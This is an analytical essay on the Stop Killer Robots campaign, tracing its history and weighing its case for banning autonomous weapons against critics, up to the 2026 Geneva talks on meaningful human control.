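# The Stop Killer Robots campaign and the case for banning autonomous weapons

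## Who wants the ban, and what they want banned

Stop Killer Robots is an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that wants states to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons. Seven organisations founded it in New York in October 2012, and it launched publicly in London in April 2013, calling for a complete ban. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition until 2021. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has never joined, but since 2021 it has asked states to adopt binding rules that it proposed. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a treaty.

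### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, uses sensor data to select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention. The sensor may be a radar, a heat detector, or a camera linked to software that recognises objects. The defining feature is that nobody approves the particular target. A drone whose pilot watches a video feed and decides when to strike is therefore not an autonomous weapon, even if software helps fly it.

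This wording has no official status, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that international forums have no agreed definition. But the leading versions differ little. The US Defense Department asks whether a weapon can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, a test that Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande discuss in *Defining Autonomy* (CSIS, 2026). The definition in Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* also depends on sensor processing replacing human input.

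Human Rights Watch started from a narrower term, the "fully autonomous weapon". In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity*, the 2012 report that brought the issue to a wide public, the authors sorted robotic weapons by what the human does:

- **Human in the loop:** the robot selects targets and delivers force only on a human command.
- **Human on the loop:** the robot selects targets and delivers force by itself, while an operator watches and can override it.
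- **Human out of the loop:** the robot does both without any human input or interaction.

*Losing Humanity* uses "fully autonomous" for all weapons in the last class and for those in the middle class whose operators have no real chance to stop them, since such operators do not control the weapon. One example is the C-RAM, a US gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. The paper quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer, who says the operator has about half a second to overrule the machine and that few are willing to try. Researchers call this readiness to trust a machine, even against the evidence, automation bias. Swarms are also hard to supervise. In tests in August 2012, one person commanded a swarm of aircraft with a laptop and a military radio, but many experts thought it implausible that one person could properly oversee dozens or hundreds of them. *Losing Humanity*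 left the question of where supervision stops being real to further study, and the later standard of meaningful human control is an attempt to draw that line.

*Losing Humanity* (2012) classed the C-RAM and the Phalanx, the naval system it was developed from, as "automatic" rather than fully autonomous because they follow a pre-programmed sequence against incoming munitions. The US Navy first installed the Phalanx on a ship in 1980. Under the broader definition, a Phalanx that fires without an operator's approval is an autonomous weapon system. A ban on fully autonomous weapons in the 2012 sense would therefore have allowed the Phalanx, while a ban on every autonomous weapon system would remove it from the ships of some two dozen navies.

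### The rules of war and the forum in Geneva

International humanitarian law, also known as the laws of war, limits whom and what armed forces may attack and by what means. Its first rule, *distinction*, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the military targets. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, so where fighters wear no uniform, soldiers have to judge by conduct.

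*Proportionality* forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage anticipated. A court judges this by what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected at the time, whatever the eventual death toll. *Military necessity* permits only the force needed to defeat the enemy, and never excuses a breach of the other rules. It does not permit shooting a soldier who has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight.

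The *Martens clause*, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, keeps people under the protection of the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience where no specific rule applies. Campaigners value the clause because no existing treaty prohibits autonomous weapons as a class.

States have mostly discussed that absence under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty with protocols on particular weapons. In 1995, states agreed on a protocol banning blinding lasers, before any army had used them in war. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains, so any one of them can block an agreement. The rule was already a worry in November 2013, when the parties, then 117, considered whether to hold a four-day meeting of experts on the subject. *Our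 first year of campaigning*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, recalls that nobody could be certain of the result until the chair brought down the gavel. No state objected, and the talks began the next year.

### The organisations

Human Rights Watch's Arms Division had already worked for the treaties banning blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The organization produced *Losing Humanity* with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School, where students work on live cases and research under practising lawyers. Bonnie Docherty, who held posts at both institutions, researched and wrote the report with help from two of the clinic's students.

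Article 36 is a small British organisation that studies the harm weapons do and lobbies for rules to reduce it. It is named after Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under that article, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol but accepts an obligation to review its weapons.

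The campaign drew its technical expertise largely from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of roboticists, other scientists, philosophers and lawyers formed in 2009. Its founders include Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. It has no connection with the International Committee of the Red Cross, despite the similar name.

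The ICRC was founded in Geneva in 1863 as a private association and is still one under Swiss law, but the Geneva Conventions give it tasks that no campaign group has, such as visiting prisoners of war and offering its services to the warring parties. Governments also treat its commentaries on those treaties as authoritative. It was already warning about the automation of the battlefield in its 1987 commentary on Article 36. To reach prisoners and the wounded on every side, it needs every side's trust, so the Red Cross principle of neutrality keeps it out of political controversies. This makes it awkward for the ICRC to join a coalition that publicly shames particular governments. It gives its own reading of the law and puts its own proposals to all states, so its position can overlap a great deal with the coalition's without being the same.

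### From Berlin to London

Roboticists moved first, when the International Committee for Robot Arms Control met in Berlin in 2010 and proposed an international norm against deploying autonomous weapons. In September 2011 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, indicated that his organisation was following the technology. Article 36 then became the first non-governmental organisation to call for an outright ban. It did so in March 2012 according to the coalition's launch release, or in April according to Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who followed the issue on the blog Duck of Minerva.

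Little came of these early calls. Carpenter had earlier used the lack of a campaign against autonomous weapons as a case study, and had concluded that the presence or absence of Human Rights Watch and the ICRC does more than anything else to determine which weapons campaigns become prominent. By that reasoning, the turning point came in autumn 2012. On 19 October, Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the robot arms control committee met four other groups in New York and agreed to form a coalition. The others were the Dutch peace organisation IKV Pax Christi, Mines Action Canada, the Nobel Women's Initiative and the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament movement.

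*Losing Humanity* appeared a month later, on 19 November 2012. It runs to 50 pages and deals chiefly with the danger to civilians in war from weapons that, it said, did not yet exist. It argued that such weapons could not obey the laws of war, would have no compassion to hold them back, and would leave nobody a court could fairly hold responsible. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, to pass national laws to the same effect, and to start reviewing any technology or component that could lead to them. They also asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct. The report urged states to act early because, it argued, governments seldom give up a weapon after they have paid for it. It cited military and robotics experts who expected fully autonomous weapons within 20 to 30 years.

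Two days after publication, the US Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09, signed by Deputy Secretary Ashton Carter. It was the first public national policy on autonomy in weapons. Human Rights Watch (2013) read it as the world's first moratorium because, for up to ten years, it generally allowed the department to develop or use fully autonomous systems only to deliver non-lethal force, unless senior officials waived the restriction. That reading was generous, since a rule that officials can waive is closer to an approval procedure than to a moratorium. By the end of 2013, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote more carefully that the directive required a human in the loop "according to some views".

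Later revisions support the less hopeful reading. When the department reissued the directive in January 2023, Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense and other reporters that it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a new working group, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it set no major new limits. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered another update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

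The coalition launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013, the day after a conference of 60 people from 33 organisations. It demanded a pre-emptive and comprehensive ban by international treaty, backed by national laws (Mines Action Canada, *Non-governmental organizations convene to launch Campaign to Stop Killer Robots*, 2013). Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch was the first coordinator, and nine organisations sat on the steering committee. By that November the coalition had 48 member organisations in 23 countries.

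The coalition now has more than 300 member organisations working in over 75 countries, according to Stop Killer Robots' *About Us*. A steering committee of twelve members takes the main decisions. Human Rights Watch, Article 36 and the robot arms control committee still belong to it, as do newer members such as Amnesty International and Privacy International. The coalition is a registered association in Geneva with a small staff who work remotely from several countries. Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, joined in January 2025 after more than a decade at the ICRC. The coalition's aims have widened, and it now opposes automated killing in policing and border control as well as in war, and seeks a treaty that would prohibit some weapons and regulate others.

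### The forecast of 2012 and the weapons of 2026

The forecast was for 20 to 30 years from 2012, or between 2032 and 2042. Judging whether it has already come true requires distinguishing several kinds of technology that are all called "AI drones" in news reports.

Most drones in the war in Ukraine are under remote control, which makes them human-in-the-loop weapons. CSIS estimates that drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides. Sending one small drone at one target typically takes three to six people, including a pilot and a commander who decides on the attack. The enemy can jam the radio link, so both armies have a strong reason to move more of the work onto the drone itself. The usual first step is automatic final guidance, in which the pilot still picks the target and software steers the last stretch. ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026),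 citing the defence ministry, reports that in August 2026 a state marketplace offered Ukrainian units 46 AI products for drones, including modules for final guidance and target recognition.

Software that helps people find targets is not an autonomous weapon system as long as a person makes the decision to strike. The US military's Maven Smart System, for example, supports intelligence and targeting, and Ukraine's Delta merges reports from drones, satellites and other sensors into a shared picture of the battlefield. Automation bias can still affect someone reading a list of suggested targets as easily as someone supervising an automated gun. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to treat targeting software as a weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator, which they expect soon.

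The remaining weapons choose their own targets, and some of them are old. The Israeli Harpy, which *Losing Humanity* listed among the precursors, flies to a patrol area, searches for hostile radar signals and destroys their source. Newer weapons use cameras and can attack a much wider range of targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Operators had directed the drone on its way, but analysis of the debris showed that it picked its target using an AI system, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026). Katola (2026), in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*, reported that investigators found an Nvidia computer module in the wreckage, with object-recognition code that was still readable. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental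 Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the findings from *The New York Times*. The findings rest on Ukrainian officers and on specialists who examined the wreckage, so the evidence is physical but much of it comes from one side in the war.

Ukraine may have a counterpart in the Bumblebee, a drone made by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt's company. Soldiers told reporters in March that the drone can fly with or without a pilot, and that its software can pick out a particular target from a stored set, lock on and complete the attack. It would seem to meet the definition when it flies without a pilot, unless someone selects the individual target before launch.

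Bondar and Mande nevertheless write that no army has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, and that Russia has come closest with another drone, the V2U. A few pages later, they describe Russia as fielding fully autonomous systems. The two statements can be reconciled because the first uses a stricter standard, which requires the machine to plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, find and identify the target, and work out how to strike it. A weapon that falls well short of this standard can still select the people it kills.

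By the plainer test, the forecast was too cautious by at least six years, if the analysis of the Zaporizhzhia wreckage is right. It was also wrong about what such a weapon would need. Much of the argument in 2012 was about whether engineers could ever build a machine that reasons like a person, but the drone at the petrol station apparently needed only a small commercial computer and object-recognition software. In November 2026, activists told the Associated Press that drones able to strike independently had appeared in a few conflicts but had not been widely rolled out.

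## The argument for a ban, premise by premise

*Losing Humanity* gave several reasons for a ban, and Human Rights Watch has added to them in later reports written with the Harvard clinic. Put in order, the argument runs:

1. Fully autonomous weapons cannot obey the laws of war.
2. When such a weapon kills unlawfully, no court could fairly hold anyone accountable.
3. Killing by machine offends human dignity and the public conscience.
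4. The weapons remove compassion from war, make wars easier to start and help dictators repress their own people.
5. Existing law cannot deal with these dangers, and only a new treaty will.

Conclusion: states should prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty.

In 2012 the third premise was about public conscience, and the appeal to dignity came later. The first four premises are separate grounds for concern, so the case for a ban could still succeed if one of them were wrong. But it requires the claim that a new treaty is needed, because otherwise armies could address the other concerns under existing law.

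### Obeying the laws of war

Human Rights Watch illustrates each of the main rules of war with an example. In its example for distinction, two children are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and their frightened mother runs after them, shouting at them to stop. The soldier could see that she is afraid and that the children are playing, and hold fire. A fully autonomous weapon might detect only two armed people and a third running toward it. Soldiers have to read intentions to tell such a family from fighters, and Human Rights Watch argues that this requires emotions. It cites the philosopher Marcello Guarini and the computer scientist Paul Bello, who argue that a system without emotional states cannot use its own states to predict what others will feel or do.

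In the proportionality case, an autonomous aircraft has correctly located an enemy leader in a city. Cars come and go, and a school bus may drive into the area, so the expected civilian harm keeps changing. The aircraft also has to weigh that harm against the value of killing the leader, which depends on who the leader is and how the war is going.

In an example about military necessity, a robot sentry has shot an intruder once. The blast may only have knocked the intruder down, or the intruder may be faking an injury, slightly wounded and easy to capture, or too badly hurt to threaten anyone. A sentry that cannot tell which of these is true might shoot again unnecessarily.

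Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks engineers can build the rules of war into a weapon. His "ethical governor" is software that must approve every attack. It first checks the attack against the laws of war and the army's rules of engagement, using a series of yes-or-no questions. A single violation stops the attack, and a permitted attack goes ahead only if the weapon's orders require it. The governor then uses stored statistics and live sensor data to estimate how likely the strike is to succeed and how much civilian damage it would do. The weapon may fire only if the attack keeps civilian damage to a minimum, given the military necessity of the target.

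This design would help more in the case of the school bus than in the case of the mother. If the sensors detect the bus, the software can recalculate faster than any pilot, although a person still has to tell it what the leader's death is worth in civilian lives. With the toy guns, the system could fail before any rule applies, because the governor's check on whether the target is a combatant can only be as good as the weapon's perception. Arkin expected such machines to obey the law better than soldiers, since they would have no anger and no fear for their own lives, but he accepted that it was too early to know whether the governor would work.

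Benjamin Wittes (2012) disputed the premise on different grounds in *Does Human Rights Watch Prefer Disproportionate and Indiscriminate Humans*. Wittes, then editor in chief of the national security site Lawfare, granted for the sake of argument that no machine would ever handle the mother and her children as well as a person. But he argued that a total ban makes sense only if machines are worse everywhere. If they protect civilians better in even a few settings, banning them there preserves human errors that technology could have prevented. His examples included an undersea weapon that hunts enemy military submarines, since hardly any civilian vessel resembles the target, and a missile defence system like Israel's Iron Dome, where a human operator may do nothing but slow the response. Wittes called himself agnostic about whether machines would turn out better, but objected to deciding the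 question in advance.

Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) replies that one can almost always imagine a lawful use for a bad weapon. Defenders of cluster munitions used to describe a strike on a lone military target in an empty desert, yet armies used the munitions in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. The comparison works well for a camera-guided drone, which an army can send to a city as easily as to a desert, but badly for a torpedo that recognises only submarines. On missile defence, *Making the Case* answers that automatic systems can do the job as effectively and more predictably, but those systems are also autonomous weapons under the broader definition in use today. The reply also concedes a good deal, because it accepts that machines can obey the law in some places and argues only that armies will not keep them there.

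Some parts of the premise hold up better than others in 2026. Much of the early reasoning assumed that programmers would have to plan for every situation in advance, and would fail because the number of possible situations is unlimited. Current AI models instead learn from examples and can interpret scenes that no designer foresaw. A leading model given clear video and sound of the mother and her children would very probably describe correctly what was happening. Nobody has shown that such a model feels fear, so the claim that a machine needs emotions to recognise them looks wrong.

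A weapon in the field may not be able to do the same. A cheap drone carries a small computer and has to work in smoke and at speed while the enemy tries to fool it. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) gives more recent evidence, from software that armies already use to help choose targets. Some of it locates people through their phones, but even with a better model, data from phone masts would not give a precise position or show who is holding the phone. Human Rights Watch also hedges more than it did in 2012, with phrases such as "at least at this point", although it still considers it implausible that machines will ever make these judgements adequately.

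Another part of the premise would hold however capable the machine became. The ICRC told states in 2018 that the law requires the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks to make certain judgements themselves. On that reading, a commander cannot hand the duty to a machine, even if the machine would judge better. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College, and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, accept that humans must make the subjective judgements but say they can make them before launch. Human Rights Watch objects that proportionality depends on conditions at the moment of attack, and a commander at launch cannot know where a school bus will be. Both sides have a point, and which is right seems to depend on how long and how widely the weapon searches. A commander can judge proportionality fairly well for a ten-minute search over open sea, but would be guessing for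 a day-long search over a city.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) considers the possible defendants one at a time, starting with the machine. A crime requires a forbidden act and a guilty mind, such as an intent to kill civilians. A weapon can carry out the act but has no intent. International courts generally try only human beings, and a machine would not experience a court's sentence as punishment.

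A commander who deploys a weapon in order to kill civilians is guilty, and nobody disputes that. The harder case is a commander who sends it out in good faith. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors can answer for crimes that their subordinates commit, but Human Rights Watch sees four obstacles:

- The subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine without intent cannot do.
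- The commander must have known of the crime or had reason to know. It is unclear whether one robot's unlawful act would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same software.
- The commander must have failed to prevent or punish the crime. Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
- The commander must have had effective control, which a lost radio link can remove.

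Programmers would be criminally liable only if they meant the weapon to kill unlawfully, and since many people may write the code, programmers and operators could blame each other. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer, but US law protects a contractor that built a weapon to the government's precise specifications and did not hide any known danger. Without that protection, a plaintiff would still have to prove a defect. A civilian death would not be enough, because the laws of war permit some civilian deaths in a lawful attack. A no-fault fund, like those for vaccine injuries, could pay victims, but without assigning blame or deterring anyone.

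Schmitt and Thurnher reject the whole premise. They write, in a passage quoted by Human Rights Watch, that a lack of human control over one engagement "does not mean that no human is responsible". In their view, whoever decided to deploy the weapon answers for that decision. Human Rights Watch agrees in part. It accepted in 2012 that a commander who knew of the danger and recklessly deployed the weapon would probably be liable, and it concedes that holding the state that used the weapon responsible would be relatively easy. The gap is therefore smaller than the premise suggests, and covers harm that no individual intended or had reason to expect.

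Some of what remains has little to do with autonomy. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing 290 civilians. US courts barred suits against both the government and the maker of the air-defence weapon, and Human Rights Watch uses the case to show how hard a civil claim over an autonomous weapon would be. But the *Vincennes* had a human crew, and a US Defense Department investigation found that combat stress may have played a significant role. Wartime government immunity blocked the families' claims, and it also protects users of ordinary weapons.

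Autonomy makes more difference in criminal law. When a soldier murders a civilian, a court can try the soldier even if the commander knew nothing. If a machine does the killing, there is no soldier to try, and the machine could kill unlawfully several times before any commander had notice. States could close much of this gap with a rule. Human Rights Watch suggests that a ban treaty could make anyone who broke it responsible for what the weapon did. A treaty that allowed some autonomous weapons could also make the person who activates one responsible for keeping it within set limits.

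### Dignity and the public conscience

Christof Heyns, a UN special rapporteur on unlawful killings, asked whether machines could target properly, and then whether they should hold power over life and death even if they could. The dignity argument addresses the second question. *Heed the Call* (Human Rights Watch, 2018) argues that anyone who takes a life must understand what that life is worth. A machine cannot understand this, so it reduces its victim to an object, however good its sensors are.

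One difficulty is that people killed by artillery fire or mines do not receive individual consideration either. Defenders of the argument can answer that a human gunner at least chose the target. The ICRC similarly holds that the process behind a decision to kill matters as well as the result. Whether that difference justifies a ban is a moral question that technical evidence will not settle.

Human Rights Watch uses the Martens clause to turn this moral argument into a legal one. It argues that the clause applies because no treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, so states must judge the weapons by the clause's two standards, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. The principles of humanity require compassion and respect for life and dignity, which a machine cannot supply. As evidence of public conscience, Human Rights Watch points to opinion polls and the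 views of experts and governments. It also cites the 1995 ban on blinding lasers as a precedent, because supporters of that ban called the weapons abhorrent to the conscience of humanity.

Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. Some read it as a reminder that customary law still applies when treaties are silent. Others treat humanity and public conscience as independent rules that can make a weapon unlawful. The jurist Antonio Cassese took a middle view, that the two standards guide the interpretation of other rules in case of doubt. The United States told the Geneva talks in 2015 that the clause does not prohibit any particular weapon, though it accepted the clause as a useful way to discuss the ethics. Human Rights Watch argues that states have to take the two standards into account on any of these readings. That is a good reason to negotiate a new rule, but it does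 not show that autonomous weapons are already illegal.

The polls do show widespread unease:

| Survey | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Charli Carpenter, 2013 | National survey of Americans | 55% opposed the "trend toward using" the weapons |
| Open Roboethics initiative, 2015 | 1,002 people in 54 countries | 56% opposed developing and using them; 67% wanted an international ban |
| Ipsos, 2017 | 11,500 people in 25 countries | 56% opposed their use |
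| Belgian national survey, 2018 | About 1,000 people | 60% wanted Belgium to support a ban; 23% disagreed |

These numbers should be read with care. In *Making the Case*, Human Rights Watch gave the American result as 68 percent because it left out people with no opinion, which implies they were about a fifth of the sample. It also stresses that 73 percent of active-duty military respondents were opposed, but a national survey reaches few serving soldiers. The 2015 survey averaged fewer than 19 people per country. Its most revealing result may be that 34 percent of all respondents said their main reason for opposing the weapons was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, an objection that better accuracy would presumably not remove.

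Others' views do depend on the circumstances. In 2016, Michael Horowitz, who later discussed the 2023 directive with reporters as a Pentagon official, published two survey experiments on Americans. Respondents became much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect US troops, and more willing to develop them when other countries might do so. Human Rights Watch itself warns that the wording of a question can influence the answers, and that polls do not always capture moral reflection. It gives more weight to experts, such as the more than 3,500 AI and robotics researchers who had signed a call for a ban by June 2018. But the signatories selected themselves, so their number is weak evidence of what experts in general believe.

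### Compassion, war and repression

Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to shoot. In an example from Human Rights Watch, a child points a gun at a soldier, who thinks of his or her own children and tries to capture the child rather than shoot. A robot might fire, perhaps lawfully. Arkin and other supporters of the technology answer that emotions also cause atrocities, and that a machine does not take revenge or panic. Human Rights Watch accepts that this has "some merit". Nobody seems to have measured whether mercy or rage has the larger effect, and the balance must differ greatly between armies.

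The argument that robots make war easier to start applies to remote-controlled weapons as well as autonomous ones. Leaders who risk no soldiers of their own may well be quicker to use force, and Human Rights Watch cites military experts who think drones have already had this effect, but those drones had human pilots. Anyone convinced by this argument should want to restrict remote-controlled weapons too, yet Human Rights Watch expressly leaves armed drones outside its proposed ban.

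Repression is a more serious worry, and better technology makes it worse. When a dictator orders troops to fire on a crowd, they may refuse or change sides. Machines would remove that risk, and a regime could strip out any software that restrained them. A treaty might not bind such a regime, but a ban on production could make the weapons harder for it to buy.

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* extends the argument from war to policing. Soldiers may generally attack enemy fighters, but police may use force only when it is necessary and proportionate to the threat, and may kill only as a last resort to protect life. An officer can talk an armed person down, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could. People may also not know how to behave in front of an armed robot, which could mistake their fear for a threat.

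Protests are harder still, because peaceful demonstrators may wear masks and helmets or carry mock weapons, and they keep their rights even if a few others in the crowd are violent. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, stated that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against an assembly. Peter Asaro adds that a government might not need to fire them, because the threat could be enough to keep people at home. Wittes's reply about submarines and missiles has no obvious counterpart in policing, where the targets are always people.

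### Whether existing law is enough

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman have argued against a ban since the campaign began. In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, they expect engineers to automate weapons gradually, one function at a time. They want states to apply the existing laws of war, review weapons rigorously, and develop shared standards as the technology matures. They argue that a ban would mean giving up weapons that might spare civilians. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they call it "especially pernicious" to prohibit research before anyone knows what it might achieve.

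Opponents of a ban also worry that some states would not obey it. Anderson and Waxman predicted that somebody, perhaps in China or Russia, would build and sell a weapon that attacks whatever is shooting at it without regard for civilians. Such a weapon is easier to make than a lawful one. Scrupulous states would then need fast autonomous defences against it, which a ban would have denied them.

Human Rights Watch makes a good case that existing law is not enough. In 2016 it knew of fewer than 30 states with a process for reviewing new weapons. States need not publish the results, no outside body checks them, and Human Rights Watch had found no example of a state abandoning a weapon because it failed a review. The reviews cover weapons for use in war, so they would miss police use. A treaty could also cover development and production, while the laws of war mostly govern use.

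Human Rights Watch's answer on compliance is weaker. It argues that a ban stigmatizes a weapon and so influences even states that never sign, and it cites the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions. Stigma may well restrain governments that care about their reputation, but it offers less protection against an enemy who expects a decisive advantage, the case Anderson and Waxman have in mind.

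Anderson (2017) later asked why states were rushing to regulate hypothetical weapons when they showed little interest in a treaty on cyber-weapons, which already existed and were spreading. The drone at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia shows that autonomous weapons are no longer hypothetical. This answers part of Anderson's objection, but it also weakens the campaign's case for acting before anyone has the weapons.

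### A total ban or limits on use

The dignity argument supports an absolute prohibition only on weapons that target people. A system that shoots down missiles reduces nobody to an object. Wittes's submarine hunter is a less clear case, since it identifies a vessel but kills the crew. The repression argument supports a complete ban on police use, together with controls on production and sale.

The arguments from the laws of war and from accountability support limits on autonomous weapons rather than a ban. If a weapon misclassifies people, states can keep it out of places where people are present. If the commander cannot foresee what it will hit, states can restrict how long it searches, over what area and for which kinds of target, and hold the commander responsible for following those restrictions. The appeal to public conscience gives states a reason to write new rules but does not settle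 how strict they should be.

Human Rights Watch's argument for a total ban rather than limits depends on a lesson it draws from cluster munitions, that armies will not respect the limits once they own the weapons. This prediction about how governments behave under pressure may be correct, but it has to be strong enough to justify giving up the submarine hunter and the missile shield as well.

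## From a total ban to a treaty of prohibitions and regulations

In 2013 the coalition wanted a pre-emptive ban on fully autonomous weapons. It now wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, which diplomats call the two-tier approach. The text that states drafted in Geneva between 2024 and 2026 has the same structure, but its provisions are much weaker.

### How a definition could empty the ban

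A ban on fully autonomous weapons covers only what governments agree to call fully autonomous. By its own government's description, Britain could have signed the ban in 2013 and kept every weapon it had. In June of that year, two months after the coalition's launch, a British minister told Parliament that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. According to Hansard's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), the minister added that a few defensive systems could run in automatic mode, but always with "a person involved in setting the parameters".

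It could probably have kept its future weapons too. A 2011 Ministry of Defence paper described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. The ministry thought it "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and considered this legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. Such an aircraft selects its own targets, yet a government could deny that it was "fully" autonomous because a person had chosen the area and the type of target. Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, a submission to the British Parliament, added that the term "fully autonomous" misses gradual change, because automating only some of a weapon's functions can already reduce human control too far.

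Article 36 proposed a way around this in an April 2013 paper on British policy. It pointed out that humans would set some parameters for any weapon anyone expects to field, so setting parameters cannot be enough to count as control. It still wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, but as part of a wider legal duty to keep every individual attack under meaningful human control. This duty is harder for a government to avoid through its definition of a weapon, because it has to show what its commanders know and can do.

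The rest of the coalition was slow to agree. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's IHRC, treated a ban on fully autonomous weapons as equivalent to a requirement of human control. But the requirement also governs weapons that few people want to ban, such as missile defences. UNA-UK (2018), a British member of the coalition, still described the aim as a pre-emptive ban. In November 2019 the coalition published treaty elements that combined a general duty of control with prohibitions on some weapons and rules for the others. Human Rights Watch's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presented the same design to American readers.

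The new design also requires states to give up less. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, from June 2026, says openly that the aim is not to ban all autonomous weapons, so a navy can support it and still keep the Phalanx.

### What meaningful human control requires

Meaningful human control means that a person understands what a weapon will attack, where and when, and can limit it. Article 36 named three minimum requirements in 2013. The people planning an attack need information about the target area, the reason for treating an object as a target, and the weapon's likely effects. A human operator must start the attack with a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

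Others have since filled out the list. The research service of the German parliament, in Deutscher Bundestag's *Menschliche Kontrolle beim Einsatz letaler autonomer Waffensysteme* (2026), includes predictability and an effective means of intervention among its criteria. Together with the limits on time and place that Article 36 discussed, there are five main components:

- **A predictable system:** the weapon responds to sensor signals in ways its users can foresee, and does not change its own targets after launch.
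- **An informed user:** the commander knows what the sensors might mistake for a target, and who and what is in the area.
- **Limits on time and place:** the search ends before the commander's information about the area goes out of date.
- **The ability to intervene:** somebody can call off or disable the weapon soon enough to matter.
- **Accountability:** an identifiable person answers for the attack.

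One component can sometimes make up for a shortfall in another. Nobody can recall a missile defence system's shot after it has fired, but a captain who switches the system on briefly over empty sea knows fairly well what it will hit. Article 36 acknowledged that this was the usual argument that such systems are lawful, but complained that British policy gave no guidance on how to set limits on time and area.

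The standard differs from having "a human in the loop", which describes only a person's place in the sequence of events. Someone who spends a few seconds approving each suggested target is in the loop but may control very little. Article 36 (2015) said in a briefing for British politicians that control has to be more than pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. The captain with the missile defence system, by contrast, approves no individual shot but controls the attack as a whole.

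### The wording in Geneva

The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body in which states discuss autonomous weapons, began work in 2024 on a draft called the rolling text. The December 2025 version, the group's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Britain had already used a similar phrase in a 2022 policy that called weapons without "context-appropriate human involvement" unacceptable, according to UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons*. The qualifier "context-appropriate" is sensible, because a gun defending a ship needs different supervision from a drone over a town, but it also leaves each state considerable room to decide what the context requires.

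To achieve this control, the December draft said that states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command and limit its types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. They should also stop it from significantly changing its own mission, including through machine learning during an operation, and make sure that someone can deactivate it in time or that it disables itself. These measures closely resemble Article 36's components.

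The Geneva draft and the coalition's position differ more on legal consequences. The draft treated human control as a means of complying with international law, whereas the coalition also values it for moral reasons. A version from November 2024 prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate control, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025, the wording was only that states "should" ensure such control. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit prohibition and said that the substance of the standard mattered more than its name.

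States adopted a final version by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for late changes that weakened it. The adopted text no longer mentions design and development, ethics, or the need for weapons to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Article 36 (2024) had warned that the consensus procedure would weaken the draft.

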